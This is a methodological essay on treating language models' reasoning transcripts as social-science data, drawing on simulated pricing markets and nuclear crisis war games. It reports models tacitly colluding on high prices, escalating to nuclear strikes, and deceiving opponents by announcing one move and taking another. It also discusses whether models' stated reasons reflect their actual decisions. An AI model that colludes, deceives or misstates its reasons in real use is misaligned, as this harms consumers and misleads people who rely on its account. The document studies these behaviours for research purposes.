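# Using Language Models' Reasoning Transcripts as Data in Social Science Simulations

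## What these simulations are and what their transcripts contain

A language model simulation is an experiment in which a researcher has a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, play a person or an organisation. The model might play a head of state in a military crisis, a firm setting prices or a citizen filling in a questionnaire, and the researcher records what it chooses. The method is new and has spread quickly. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) report in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that a database search for work on language models in social or agent-based simulation returned 1,266 records from 2023 onwards.

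Because these programs produce text, they can also give reasons for their choices, and researchers have begun to treat those reasons as data, much as historians treat cabinet minutes. A *language model agent* is a language model that a researcher has given a role, a situation and a set of actions. A *reasoning transcript* is any text in which a model sets out considerations relevant to its choice.

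### How a model comes to play a part

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. The prompt alone gives a general-purpose model the role of a president or a shopkeeper.

In the simplest case to follow, the models play firms. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four language models compete in an artificial market. The standing instructions begin "You are the pricing manager of Firm A" and then state that there are four firms, each unit costs 1.00, prices must be between 0 and 5, and the number of rounds is unknown. Every round, the model receives a table of the last 20 rounds and must reply with a price, a plan of at most 40 words and an "insight" of at most 40 words, each in a labelled field. An ordinary computer program then calculates each firm's sales from the four prices, using a demand formula that the models never see, adds a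 row to the table and sends the next prompt. The model's only memory between rounds is the table and its last plan and insight, which the next prompt includes. Lee ran each of 11 mixtures of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. With four models replying every round, this produced 176,000 replies, each with a plan and an insight.

Simulated state leaders work the same way but produce more text. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulates eight nations named after colours, each a simplified version of a real one, and has the same model play all eight. Each agent's prompt describes every nation's history and aims and scores its character. Orange, for example, scores 10 out of 10 for aggression. On each of 14 simulated days, an agent writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, then picks from 27 actions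 that range from waiting to trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. A separate language model then writes a short account of what the day's actions led to, which is included in the next day's prompts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) has models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis and collects several pieces of reasoning per turn.

Simulated survey respondents usually get a single prompt with no further conversation, and transcripts of their reasoning exist only if researchers ask for them and keep them. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the prompt begins "You are a resident of Baltimore answering a local survey", supplies a real respondent's profile and earlier answers, and lists the new questions. It asks for only the answer text, so the study has no reasons to analyse. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic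 Survey Panels* (2026) uses a less detailed prompt, which names four demographic attributes in one instruction and then lists the questions.

A model builds its reply piece by piece, and the software draws each piece at random from a set of likely candidates. The same prompt can therefore produce a different price and a different reason on the next run. Lee's repeated runs of a given mixture differ only because of this randomness. A reader cannot tell from a single striking passage whether it is typical.

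### The contrast with rule-based simulations

Social scientists simulated societies on computers long before language models existed. In a classical agent-based model, the researcher writes each agent's decision rule. For example, a firm's rule might be to match the lowest price if any rival is cheaper, and otherwise to raise its own price by one cent. When prices in such a market collapse, the researcher knows which line of the rule caused the collapse and can change that line and run the market again.

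Economists later simulated firms that learn. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) builds on earlier work with Q-learning, an algorithm that tries out prices over a long training period and comes to favour those that have been profitable. In that work, the researcher writes the learning procedure but not the behaviour that emerges from it. Fish and colleagues replaced the algorithm with a language model and told it in everyday words to maximise long-run profit. Pairs of these agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and changing a few harmless-looking phrases in the instructions moved the prices further.

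In that last design, no one has written the rule that connects a rival's price cut to the agent's response. The rule is somewhere in the billions of numbers that make up the model, and the researcher cannot look it up. Reasoning transcripts appeal to researchers mostly because they seem to supply this missing rule in plain English. But a written rule in a classical model causes the agent's behaviour by construction, whereas a transcript is another output of the model. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) calls such a trace a hypothesis about the process behind the action.

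The two approaches mix in practice. Lee's demand formula is a classical rule, and so are the fixed amounts by which each action in the Rivera simulation raises or lowers a nation's military capacity or GDP. The language model makes the decisions. Taillandier and colleagues favour keeping the model's role small and explicit when a study aims to explain causes.

### What training puts into the model

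Developers build a language model in two broad stages, and each leaves marks on a transcript.

In the longer stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, encyclopaedias and computer code. A model can sound like a defence minister without further help because the collection includes writing by ministers, their biographers and many novelists. It also includes textbooks on deterrence and oligopoly, and quite possibly the published study that a simulation is meant to reproduce. The collection ends at a date called the training cutoff, and Taillandier and colleagues note that Western and English-language material dominates it.

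Developers then tune the model to follow instructions and give answers people like. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's outputs and the developer retrains it to produce more of what scored well. A tuned model playing a ruthless dictator still has a trained tendency to be helpful and avoid harm, which the researcher did not introduce.

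It is hard to isolate how much this affects behaviour. Of the five models that Rivera and colleagues tested, only GPT-4-Base had not been tuned on human feedback, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it escalated most. That fits the idea that tuning restrains models, but the comparison relies on a single untuned model. Rivera and colleagues expected that model to give less precise answers anyway, and it saw a shorter record of past events because its prompt had less room.

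Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that a model's fluent reasons need not rest on any stable set of beliefs, because predicting the next word is a different objective from forming and revising beliefs. They accept that people also make up reasons after the fact, but hold that human justifications still draw on memory and values that a listener can trace. Whether a given model has anything comparable is an empirical question that its training alone does not settle.

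### Four kinds of transcript

Suppose that in a market like Lee's, Firm B cuts its price from 2.10 to 1.95, and the model playing Firm A keeps its price at 2.10. Each of the four invented texts below could explain that choice.

An *elicited rationale* is an explanation that the researcher's prompt asks for, usually as a field in the model's reply. Lee's plans and insights are elicited rationales, and so is the private reasoning in the Rivera simulation.

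> Matching B's cut would start a price war.
> Holding at 2.10 protects our profit over the long run.

*Reasoning tokens*, also called the chain of thought, are the working text that many newer models produce before they answer, whether or not the researcher asked for reasons. (Tokens are the pieces from which a model builds text.) This working text tends to read like notes.

> B at 1.95, my quantity down from 0.18 to 0.16. Matching wins some back, but C and D would follow.
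> Only one round so far, B may come back up. Hold 2.10.

A *provider summary* is a shortened version of those tokens, which the company running the model shows in place of the original.

> Considering how to respond to Firm B's lower price.
> Holding seems better than matching, since other firms might follow.

An *after-the-fact explanation* is an account that the researcher asks for after the model has made its choice, for instance by sending the model its decision and asking why.

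> I kept the price at 2.10 because our product is worth it.
> Cutting would have sent customers the wrong signal about quality.

The invented summary omits the possibility that B's cut might be temporary. The after-the-fact explanation mentions quality, which appears in none of the other three. A study that coded only one of these texts would report a different motive depending on which one it used. Any of them may also fail to reflect what produced the price, which is why Lee treats the agents' plans as description and does not claim that they reveal a mechanism.

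The boundary between an elicited rationale and an after-the-fact explanation is less clear than the definitions suggest, because a model writes its reply from beginning to end. Rivera and colleagues put the reasoning field before the actions so that the reasoning could influence them. Lee's reply format puts the price before the plan, so the written plan cannot have shaped that price, but it can shape the next one because it is included in the next prompt.

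### What a researcher can get from a commercial model

In most studies, researchers pay the company that made the model for access over the internet. They can nearly always obtain elicited rationales and after-the-fact explanations, because both are ordinary output. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, charges customers for reasoning tokens and reports how many the model used, but does not show them. According to *Thinking*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, no setting gives access to the raw reasoning text. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but with the newer Claude models they must ask for it in the request.

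Summaries also go missing. *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of Google's developer guide, warns readers to expect blocks with an empty or absent summary. On OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that the "concise" summary setting had stopped returning text. A researcher could lose a variable this way halfway through data collection.

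Researchers can't dependably obtain a model's hidden reasoning by asking the model to copy it into the visible answer. Anthropic warns that several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, might refuse such requests. A prompt that asks for the model's full reasoning could therefore leave gaps in the data, though an ordinary "give your reason in one sentence" asks for less.

Hidden reasoning also makes visible reasoning harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both reject requests to turn it off. When such a model gives its rationale before its action, the rationale may still follow long hidden reasoning that already settled the choice. The models that Rivera and colleagues used had no hidden stage, so the same prompt sent to a current model produces a different kind of transcript. Researchers who need the full reasoning tokens generally have to use an open-weight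 model, which they can run themselves because its developer publishes the files, and that may not be the model the study is about.

### Four claims from one sentence

Researchers collect transcripts as evidence for claims, and they can cite the same sentence in support of quite different ones. An example is the line "Matching B's cut would start a price war" from the invented rationale.

| What the claim is about | How a study might put it | What the sentence leaves open |
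|---|---|---|
| This model under this prompt | In this four-firm market, the model cites price wars when it declines to match a cut. | Whether it does so on most runs |
| AI systems more widely | Pricing software built on language models avoids undercutting because it expects retaliation. | Whether other models, prompts and real markets give the same result |
| Whether a theory hangs together | Firms that expect retaliation can keep prices high without any agreement. | Whether the agents met the theory's assumptions or repeated its textbook version |
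| People | Human managers hold their prices because they fear price wars. | Whether managers think this way |

Rivera and colleagues ask readers to interpret their results in the context of their method, not as strong evidence of how such agents would act in general. This claim is modest but still useful to anyone who plans to deploy that model with a similar prompt.

Claims about AI systems treat the models themselves as the thing under study. Other economists use language models to stand in for human subjects, but Fish and colleagues regard AI agents as a new kind of economic agent that deserves its own behavioural analysis. Lee's results show how easily claims of this sort can overgeneralize. Lee's index runs from 0 percent at competitive profit to 100 percent at full monopoly profit. Markets made up only of Claude agents reached 79 percent, Gemini markets 72 and DeepSeek markets 24, while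 GPT markets earned no more than competitive profit. The market and the prompt were the same throughout, and all four were their makers' cheapest models. An economist who tested only one of them could have found strong evidence of AI collusion or none, depending on the model.

A claim about a theory concerns whether its assumptions lead to the outcome it predicts, even if no actual firm behaves that way. In Lee's example, economists' models of price leadership predict that the firm that raises the price gains less from it than the firms that follow. Among the three language models that colluded, the one that set the highest price did earn the least, though no prompt told the agents who was leading. In a classical simulation, the researcher guarantees that the theory's assumptions hold by writing them into the rules. Language models provide no such guarantee, and the agents may have learned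 the theory in training. Taillandier and colleagues accept this kind of exploratory work only if the pattern survives repeated runs, reworded prompts and a change of model, and if some possible evidence could count against it.

Researchers need human data to support claims about people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared each one's answers to 15 attitude questions with the participant's own. The human answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the synthetic ones along about five, as if the model were applying a simple rule to a few cues. The paper concludes that such respondents cannot stand in for individuals.

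That comparison covered only answers, and reasons are harder to check. Kim and Boggust separate a claim about behaviour, such as "teens post less", from a claim about process, such as teens holding back "because of risk rather than disinterest". Data on how often teenagers post can test the behaviour claim but provide little evidence about the process claim. The sentence about price wars is also a process claim when offered as a finding about managers. Some evidence on how managers think about undercutting comes from asking them open-ended questions. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu that did this and found that managers with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills favoured undercutting.

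## Setting up a simulation whose transcripts can be analysed

Before the first run, a researcher decides what the model must write, in what order, and what the software will save. Mistakes in these choices are hard to fix, because a rerun produces different games with different reasons.

In an early example of reading models' justifications in war games, Rivera and colleagues ran ten simulations for each model in each scenario and quoted several passages that came before severe actions. In one case, GPT-3.5, playing Red, called Purple's new nuclear weapons a threat and then launched a full nuclear attack on Purple. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it."

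Two studies from 2026 reported the models' reasons as a main result. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated 21 elaborate nuclear crises. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which the only moves were to attack or do nothing.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026) ran the simulation in *Shall we play a game?* to find out why the models made their decisions as well as what they decided. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

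Every turn, each leader picks one of 30 steps on an "escalation ladder", an idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The software gives each step a number, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions, to 1000 for all-out nuclear war. The models see only verbal descriptions of the steps. The side that picks the higher step generally gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game.

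Each side goes through three phases before the turn resolves. In the reflection phase, the model judges whether the opponent's past signals matched its actions, how good its own forecasts are, and what the opponent probably thinks of it. In the forecast phase, it predicts the opponent's next step and rates the risk that it has misread the situation. In the decision phase, it announces a signal and picks an action, which may differ from the signal. It also writes a statement reconciling the action with its forecast, and a private rationale. The software passes the text of each phase word for word to the next. Payne argues from this that the reasons inform the choices, but that claim needs its own tests.

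Both sides move at the same time, so a signal reaches the opponent only on the following turn. Payne can measure deception without interpreting any text because the public signal is separate from the private action. Payne counts a signal as honest if the action falls within 50 points of it on the ladder. By that measure, GPT-5.2 matched its signals 75 percent of the time, Claude 72 percent and Gemini 50 percent. Claude matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low steps, but between 200 and 500 points it went beyond them in 70 percent of cases.

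The games lasted 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words, according to a King's College London news release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). That is roughly 1,200 words per side per turn. Payne saved 90 data fields per turn: 32 for the reflections, 8 for the forecasts, 8 for the signals, 16 for the actions, 12 for the history that each player saw and 14 for the state of the game.

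Eight of the 30 steps are concessions, and no model picked one in about 650 choices. The mildest step any model took was the return to pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times.

Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons, in 20 of 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The news release's headline also uses the figure 95 percent, but there it is the share of games in which both sides threatened or displayed nuclear force. Models threatened strategic strikes, which target cities, in 76 percent of games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

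The effect of deadlines drew the most comment. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. Twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Its median peak on the ladder rose from 175, the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, to 900. Claude's wins fell from six of six to two of six.

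Payne suspects that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that a looming defeat can overcome, but adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The deadline games also used different and mostly more alarming stories than the open-ended ones, and Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of its story. Some phrases from the stories reappear in the transcripts.

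### Chupilkin's two-move game

Chupilkin's game is a repeated security dilemma, in which each side is tempted to strike first because it fears attack. In each period, two agents each choose between ATTACK and DO_NOTHING without seeing the other's choice, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes without assigning them numbers. Attacking a passive opponent is best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

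Every game ends after ten periods, but Chupilkin tells the agents only that the number of periods is unknown. Each variant changes one feature. In one there is a third player, in another Chupilkin tells the agents that there are exactly ten periods, and in another the agents can send public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini each played every version 20 times.

| Version of the game | Games ending in war, of 80 | Wars that began in period 1 |
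|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 (65 percent) | 51 |
| Three players | 65 (81.3 percent) | 59 |
| Known end | 80 (100 percent) | 60 |
| Public messages | 34 (42.5 percent) | 33 |

The known-end result matches a textbook argument called backward induction. In the last period, no future cooperation is left to protect, so both sides attack. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period back to the start. Every version ran for at most ten periods, so the versions differed only in what the agents knew.

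The percentages pool models that behaved very differently. In the baseline, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 games and Sonnet in none, so the pooled rate of 65 percent describes neither. The direction of the effects was more consistent across models. Adding a third player raised the war rate for all four, and a known end to the game raised it to 100 percent for each.

The effect of communication is harder to interpret. Chupilkin attributes the drop in wars to signalling and reciprocity, which would require agents to read each other's messages. But a message reaches the other agent only in the next period, and nearly all the wars began in period 1. First-period wars fell from 51 to 33 before any agent had read a message from its opponent, so reading messages can't have caused that drop. A likelier cause is that the agents knew they had a public channel, or had to write something for it.

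The baseline isn't a clean comparison either. To keep the output format constant, Chupilkin also requests a message in the baseline prompt, but doesn't mention that nobody will read it. Another version could announce the channel but deliver no messages, which would separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the messages.

### Whether the reason comes before the action

The prompt in the annex of Chupilkin's paper asks for a reply in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields, and lists the fields in the order action, message, reasoning. A model that follows this order writes its action, such as ATTACK, before its reasons, although Chupilkin describes the reasoning field as containing "the arguments generated immediately before action". The prompt doesn't strictly require that order, so only the raw replies would show how often the models followed it.

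Payne's design avoids this problem for the reflections and forecasts, because the software collects them before it asks for a decision. For the decision phase, though, Payne's appendix lists the action first, then the reconciling statement, then the private rationale. If the replies followed that order, the rationales came after the choices, as the reasons in Chupilkin's study probably did.

The order of the reasoning and the answer matters because most language models can't revise what they have already written. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a template for structured reasoning stopped helping on a puzzle about a car wash once the prompt made the model state its conclusion first. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) put the same questions to models in both orders, found that the answers were inconsistent, and proposed the comparison as a test of reliability.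 Because these questions had correct answers, it was possible to see when a changed answer was wrong. In a crisis game, which has no correct answer, a change of order could raise or lower the number of attacks without anyone noticing.

Moving the reasoning field to the front is an easy fix, but asking for reasons can itself change behaviour, so a researcher can't assume that a model will play an existing game the same way once a reasoning field is added. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one scenario the power was already winning, so a strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of 30 runs. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When the prompt stayed in English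 but the instruction was to analyse in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. The 40 percent figure comes from a separate experiment, so it is less directly comparable with the other two than they are with each other.

The format of the reasons can also affect the choice. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models hard competition mathematics problems and compared free reasoning with a detailed JSON form that had fields for each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent either way. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89 percent to 53, largely because its replies ran out of space. In a further test, Haiku scored 82 percent when it reasoned in ordinary prose before filling in the form, and 54 percent when it did both at once.

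Many simulations use small, cheap models because they need thousands of replies. For these models, Fan's result supports asking for a plain paragraph of reasons followed by a short form for the choice. It also supports avoiding forced function calling, in which the model must answer by filling in the inputs to a software command. When forced to answer this way, GPT-4o-mini usually gave no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60 percent to 10 percent.

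Hidden reasoning comes before every visible field, whatever their order. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 may have weighed the options at length before it wrote ATTACK. The visible reason could be an accurate summary of that reasoning or a new justification, and researchers can't tell which from the reply's three fields.

A researcher can at least save each reply's reasoning token count, where the company reports it, and the model's reasoning effort setting. Touchent states that every model with such a setting ran at low effort to reduce cost and variation, so repeating the experiment at high effort would be a different experiment.

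The most direct check is to treat field order as an experimental condition. The researcher puts the reasons first in half the runs and the action first in the other half, then compares the choices. If they agree, the visible order made little difference to behaviour for that model in that game, though this doesn't establish that the reasons are accurate. Using field order to control when the model reasons also assumes that it writes from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which fill in a stretch of text over several passes, so a sentence's position doesn't show when the model settled its content.

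### Whether old reasons return to the prompt

A researcher also decides how much of an agent's earlier reasoning to show it again. Payne passes the reflection and forecast forward within a turn. Between turns, by Payne's description, the models receive a record of signals, actions and outcomes. Dramatic betrayals stay in this record longer, and their weight fades by about 15 percent per turn. Chupilkin instead shows each agent its own past actions, messages and reasons in every later period, but never its opponent's reasons.

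With Chupilkin's method, a plan that an agent makes in period 2 can still matter in period 7, but the agent's earlier reasons also influence its later ones. An agent that reads its own sentence about building trust is likely to write another like it, so ten such sentences from one game are weaker evidence than one from each of ten games.

It also leaves two explanations for the peace in Chupilkin's baseline. Of the 29 games with no attack in period 1, 28 stayed peaceful throughout. The agents may have kept judging cooperation to be worthwhile, or they may have stayed consistent with the text in their prompts. Running the same game with only the past actions returned would help to distinguish these explanations. Earlier reasons can't explain the 51 wars that began in period 1, because the history field is still "(none)" then.

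The stopping rule determines how much text each game produces. A two-player game that ends in period 1 yields two reasons, while one that stays peaceful for ten periods yields twenty. Most of the reasons in Chupilkin's baseline therefore come from the minority of games without a war.

### How many runs, and of which model

GPT-5.2's reversal under deadlines rests on twelve games, six wins and six losses. It lost all four open-ended games. If deadlines made no difference and the wins and losses were spread by chance, that would happen about 3 percent of the time, so the reversal is probably more than luck. But GPT-5.2 played only two games in each deadline scenario, too few to show which crises make it more aggressive.

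Chupilkin's 20 runs per model and version are enough to see large differences, but they are less useful for studying rare events. Sonnet had no wars in 20 baseline games, but a model that went to war in 14 percent of games would still produce 20 peaceful games in a row about 5 percent of the time. Showing that a model never does something would take far more runs.

Long games require many calls to the model. If each of Payne's phases takes one call, the 21 games took nearly 2,000 calls. Touchent used 3,240 calls to test nine models, three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. Touchent wrote nine rounds of history into the prompt and asked the model for one decision in the tenth. Every run starts from the same position and yields an independent observation, so a difference between two prompts can't come from earlier play. However, the model has no chance to build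 a reputation and then exploit it, which is much of what Payne wanted to study. A researcher can combine the two approaches by running a few long games, picking a critical turn, and replaying that turn many times with the history fixed.

The timing of runs also matters. Fan found that GPT-4o-mini's baseline score on the same problems moved by up to about six percentage points between batches run at different times. If all the baseline games run in one week and all the deadline games in the next, a change on the company's servers could be mistaken for an effect of the deadline. Alternating the conditions within a batch prevents this.

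Companies also replace their models, so a study needs to record exactly which one it used. Rivera and colleagues list identifiers such as gpt-4-0613, along with the settings for randomness. Payne gives a dated identifier, claude-sonnet-4-20250514, but also gemini-3-flash-preview, a preview release. Chupilkin names only "Anthropic's Sonnet" and "Google's Gemini". Anthropic has released several models called Sonnet, including the Sonnet 4 that Payne used and the Sonnet 4.6 that Touchent used. Chupilkin's most distinctive finding about a single model is that Sonnet was the one that never went to war in the baseline, but readers can't tell which Sonnet it was.

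### Chosen and executed actions

Payne's simulation includes an accident rule to imitate the confusion of a real crisis. When a side picks a step at 125 or above, where nuclear signalling begins, the software has a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving the action up by one to three steps. That side learns that the increase was unintended, but the opponent sees only the higher action. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

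One of them shows how a log can mislead readers. Payne's main text includes an extract from a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. It lists GPT-5.2's move on turn 19 as "Signal 725, Action 1000", followed by a rationale in which GPT-5.2 calls the move "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". In a footnote, Payne says that GPT-5.2 chose all-out nuclear war while describing it in those words. Anyone who reads only the extract and the footnote will conclude that the model badly misdescribed its action.

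The paragraph between them and the appendix give a different account. GPT-5.2 chose step 725, an "expanded nuclear campaign" of several tactical strikes, and the accident rule pushed it up three steps. The rationale fits what the model chose. A log that avoids the confusion would hold this for the turn:

| Field | Value on turn 19 |
|---|---|
| Announced signal | 725, expanded nuclear campaign |
| Chosen action | 725, expanded nuclear campaign |
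| Accident | Yes, three steps up |
| Executed action | 1000, all-out nuclear war |
| Action visible to the opponent | 1000, with no sign of an accident |
| Rationale | Refers to the chosen action |

Keeping these fields separate shows that GPT-5.2 chose exactly the action it had signalled, although Payne presents this turn as the moment when it exploited its reputation for restraint. If a researcher measured honesty from the executed action instead, the same turn would count as a deception of 275 points.

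The same mistake could distort Payne's finding that Claude did what it said at low steps and went further than it said at high ones, because accidents only happen at 125 or above and only push actions upwards. Accidents are too rare to explain most of a 70 percent rate, but the calculation should still use the chosen actions.

Some of Payne's results count executed actions rather than chosen ones. The study lists GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out nuclear war in 14 percent of its games, which is two games. Both were accidents in which the software raised the level of force, from step 725 in one game and step 950 in the other. Each happened on the last turn of a game that GPT-5.2 won against Gemini, so two of its six deadline wins came on turns with accidents. The published account doesn't show whether the chosen steps would have been enough to win. This problem doesn't affect the finding that no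 model ever conceded, because the accident rule doesn't apply to steps below 125.

A single number on the ladder can also make it unclear what kind of act took place. Payne's ladder puts the threat to strike cities, at 850, above an actual tactical strike, at 450, so a count of every action at 450 or above would include a side that threatened cities without firing anything. A separate yes-or-no field for whether a weapon was used would remove the ambiguity.

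Simulations without accidents need separate fields too, because software often alters a model's answer before acting on it. Chupilkin's program converts whatever is in the action field into one of the two valid moves. Rivera and colleagues told their models to take at most three actions a day besides messages, but did not strictly enforce the limit. A program that did enforce it would have to drop some actions the model had just justified. If researchers save the raw reply, the choice the software read from it and the action the simulation carried out, later readers can match each reason to the choice it was written for.

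## Finding out how much of a transcript comes from the prompt

Some of what a language model agent writes in a transcript is an *echo*, meaning that it only repeats what the prompt supplied. If the prompt describes a leader as proud, a passage about the leader's pride shows little more than that the model took in the prompt. Echoes are a problem when researchers count themes, since a theme can appear in every game just because the researcher wrote it into every prompt.

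A researcher can compare each transcript with its prompt and discount the overlap, even in someone else's finished study. To find out whether the prompt also pushed the model towards its choices, the researcher has to rerun the simulation with a changed prompt. Payne's nuclear crisis simulations are a good case for both methods because the paper prints the scenarios, the two leaders' profiles and dozens of quotations from the transcripts.

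### Comparing a transcript with its prompt

The researcher first collects everything the model could read when it wrote the passage. In Payne's simulation, that means the crisis story, the leader's profile, an intelligence assessment of the opponent, the military balance, the descriptions of the 30 steps, the questions for each phase, the record of past turns, and the model's reflection and forecast from earlier in the turn.

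The researcher then splits the transcript into reasons and marks where each one came from. Some reasons repeat or paraphrase the prompt. Others answer a question in the prompt or restate facts from the record of earlier turns. Only the remainder counts as the model's contribution, which might be an inference, a comparison, or a judgement about which of two supplied facts matters more.

Take a threat that Gemini made in a contest over mineral deposits, which Payne picked out as likely to give readers goosebumps. Gemini threatened a full nuclear launch against the other side's "population centers", then wrote "We will not accept a future of obsolescence" and "we either win together or perish together". The description of the top step on the ladder reads "Nuclear attack on capital and population centers". The scenario gives the price of failure as "technological obsolescence and economic disadvantage".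 Only the last clause has no source in the published prompt. The decision to make the threat was still Gemini's, and Payne reports that GPT-5.2 never explicitly threatened civilians. (GPT-5.2 did, however, choose the step described as "Target major cities; demand surrender".)

Some overlap will occur by chance, because any text about a nuclear crisis mentions credibility and resolve. To estimate how much, a researcher can also compare each transcript with the prompt from a different scenario. If a transcript overlaps no more with its own prompt than with the other one, the shared words are probably just the vocabulary of the subject.

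### What Payne's prompts supplied

Two of Payne's scenarios test power transition theory, which holds that war becomes more likely when a rising state challenges a dominant one. A table in the paper compares the theory's predictions with the transcripts. For the prediction about windows of opportunity, the evidence is that Payne found reasoning such as "This opportunity may not come again" in all the power transition games.

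In one of those games, Claude wrote on turn 1 that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". On turn 7 it put the same words in quotation marks and called them an instruction. Neither power transition scenario, as printed in the paper, contains the phrase. The closest line is "This is your moment to challenge the established order".

That line more likely comes from a part of the prompt that the appendix leaves out than from a misquotation by Claude. Claude produced identical wording six turns apart, and by Payne's description the simulation does not carry rationales from one turn to the next. The source may be the instructions to the aggressor, since Claude mentioned its role as aggressor just before the quotation on turn 7. One side was the aggressor in every game, so a single sentence in its instructions could produce the 100 percent even if the theory contributed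 nothing.

Someone could check the public code for the phrase. According to the blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, the scenario text is in its own file, separate from six files of profiles, military capabilities and intelligence assessments. Until someone traces the phrase, the 100 percent should not count as support for the theory. Even the printed scenarios contain much of the theory's vocabulary, calling one side the "Rising Power" and the other the "Declining Hegemon".

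The same comparison works on other quotations in the study:

| Model's words | Words in the prompt | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| "regional and global powers watching this confrontation" (Claude) | "Regional and global powers are watching this confrontation" | Very little |
| The move "will keep them guessing about my true intentions" (Claude) | Beta's leader "keeps adversaries guessing" | That a moderate opening move would serve this purpose |
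| "my own 'intuitive with bravado' style" (Gemini) | "Intuitive with bravado" | The claim to use the style on purpose |
| "The window for preemptive action is closing" (Gemini) | "The window for preemptive action is closing rapidly" | An inference that the opponent's warnings were cover for an attack |
| "The risk acceptance is high but rational" (GPT-5.2) | "Explain risk acceptance given the stakes" | The judgement that the risk was rational |

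The quotations about unpredictability matter most because Payne reads them as the "rationality of irrationality", the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a leader can gain by seeming reckless. Beta's profile lists "unpredictable" as the leader's first trait and adds that the leader is "ultimately calculating". When Gemini, playing Beta, wrote that it projected bravado while calculating underneath, it was largely restating that profile.

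Some of a transcript's content also comes from the questions in the prompt. Payne writes that the models produced their strategic assessments "unprompted", and that abilities such as reasoning about an opponent's beliefs "emerged without explicit instruction". But the questions in the reflection phase raise these subjects every turn, so the models are bound to discuss them. Payne does have evidence of how accurately they do so. Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next step missed by an average of 85 points on the ladder, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

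Some reasoning passes the audit easily. In Chupilkin's game with a known end, the agents justified attacking by backward induction, but the prompt contained only the number of periods, not that argument. The models may well have learned the argument in training, and testing for that requires a different check.

An audit should also list what the model ignored in the prompt. Payne notes that the models showed little horror at all-out nuclear war, although the simulation had reminded them of its devastating implications. The models can't have been repeating the prompt here, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because at least one reminder came with a reason to disregard it. The regime survival scenario includes the line "The nuclear taboo exists for good reason", followed by the claim that when the alternative is national annihilation, "all options must be considered".

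### Payne's defence

Payne anticipates the criticism that the prompts primed the models with Cold War history, and answers it in an appendix. One answer is that a recognisable setting is desirable because it lets the models draw on what they know. That is a fair reason to write the prompts this way, but unlike the other answers, it doesn't address whether a given sentence in a transcript came from the prompts.

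Each model played both Alpha and Beta, and Payne reports that its style persisted on both sides. Swapping sides is a good way to separate a model's habits from the influence of a leader's profile, but it can't remove the influence of anything both sides received, such as the general stakes of the crisis, the menu of steps and the scoring.

Payne also argues that the models behaved very differently under identical prompts, so the prompts can't have determined the outcome. This is correct, and it protects some of the findings. A simple way to see which ones is to treat the rate of any behaviour as a sum:

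> observed rate = the model's own tendency + the prompt's general push + this model's particular response to this prompt

Subtracting one model's rate from another's cancels the prompt's general push, which is the same for both, so the push can't explain a gap between models. A pattern common to all three models could still come from the prompt, because the design can't distinguish the prompt's effect from a tendency the models share.

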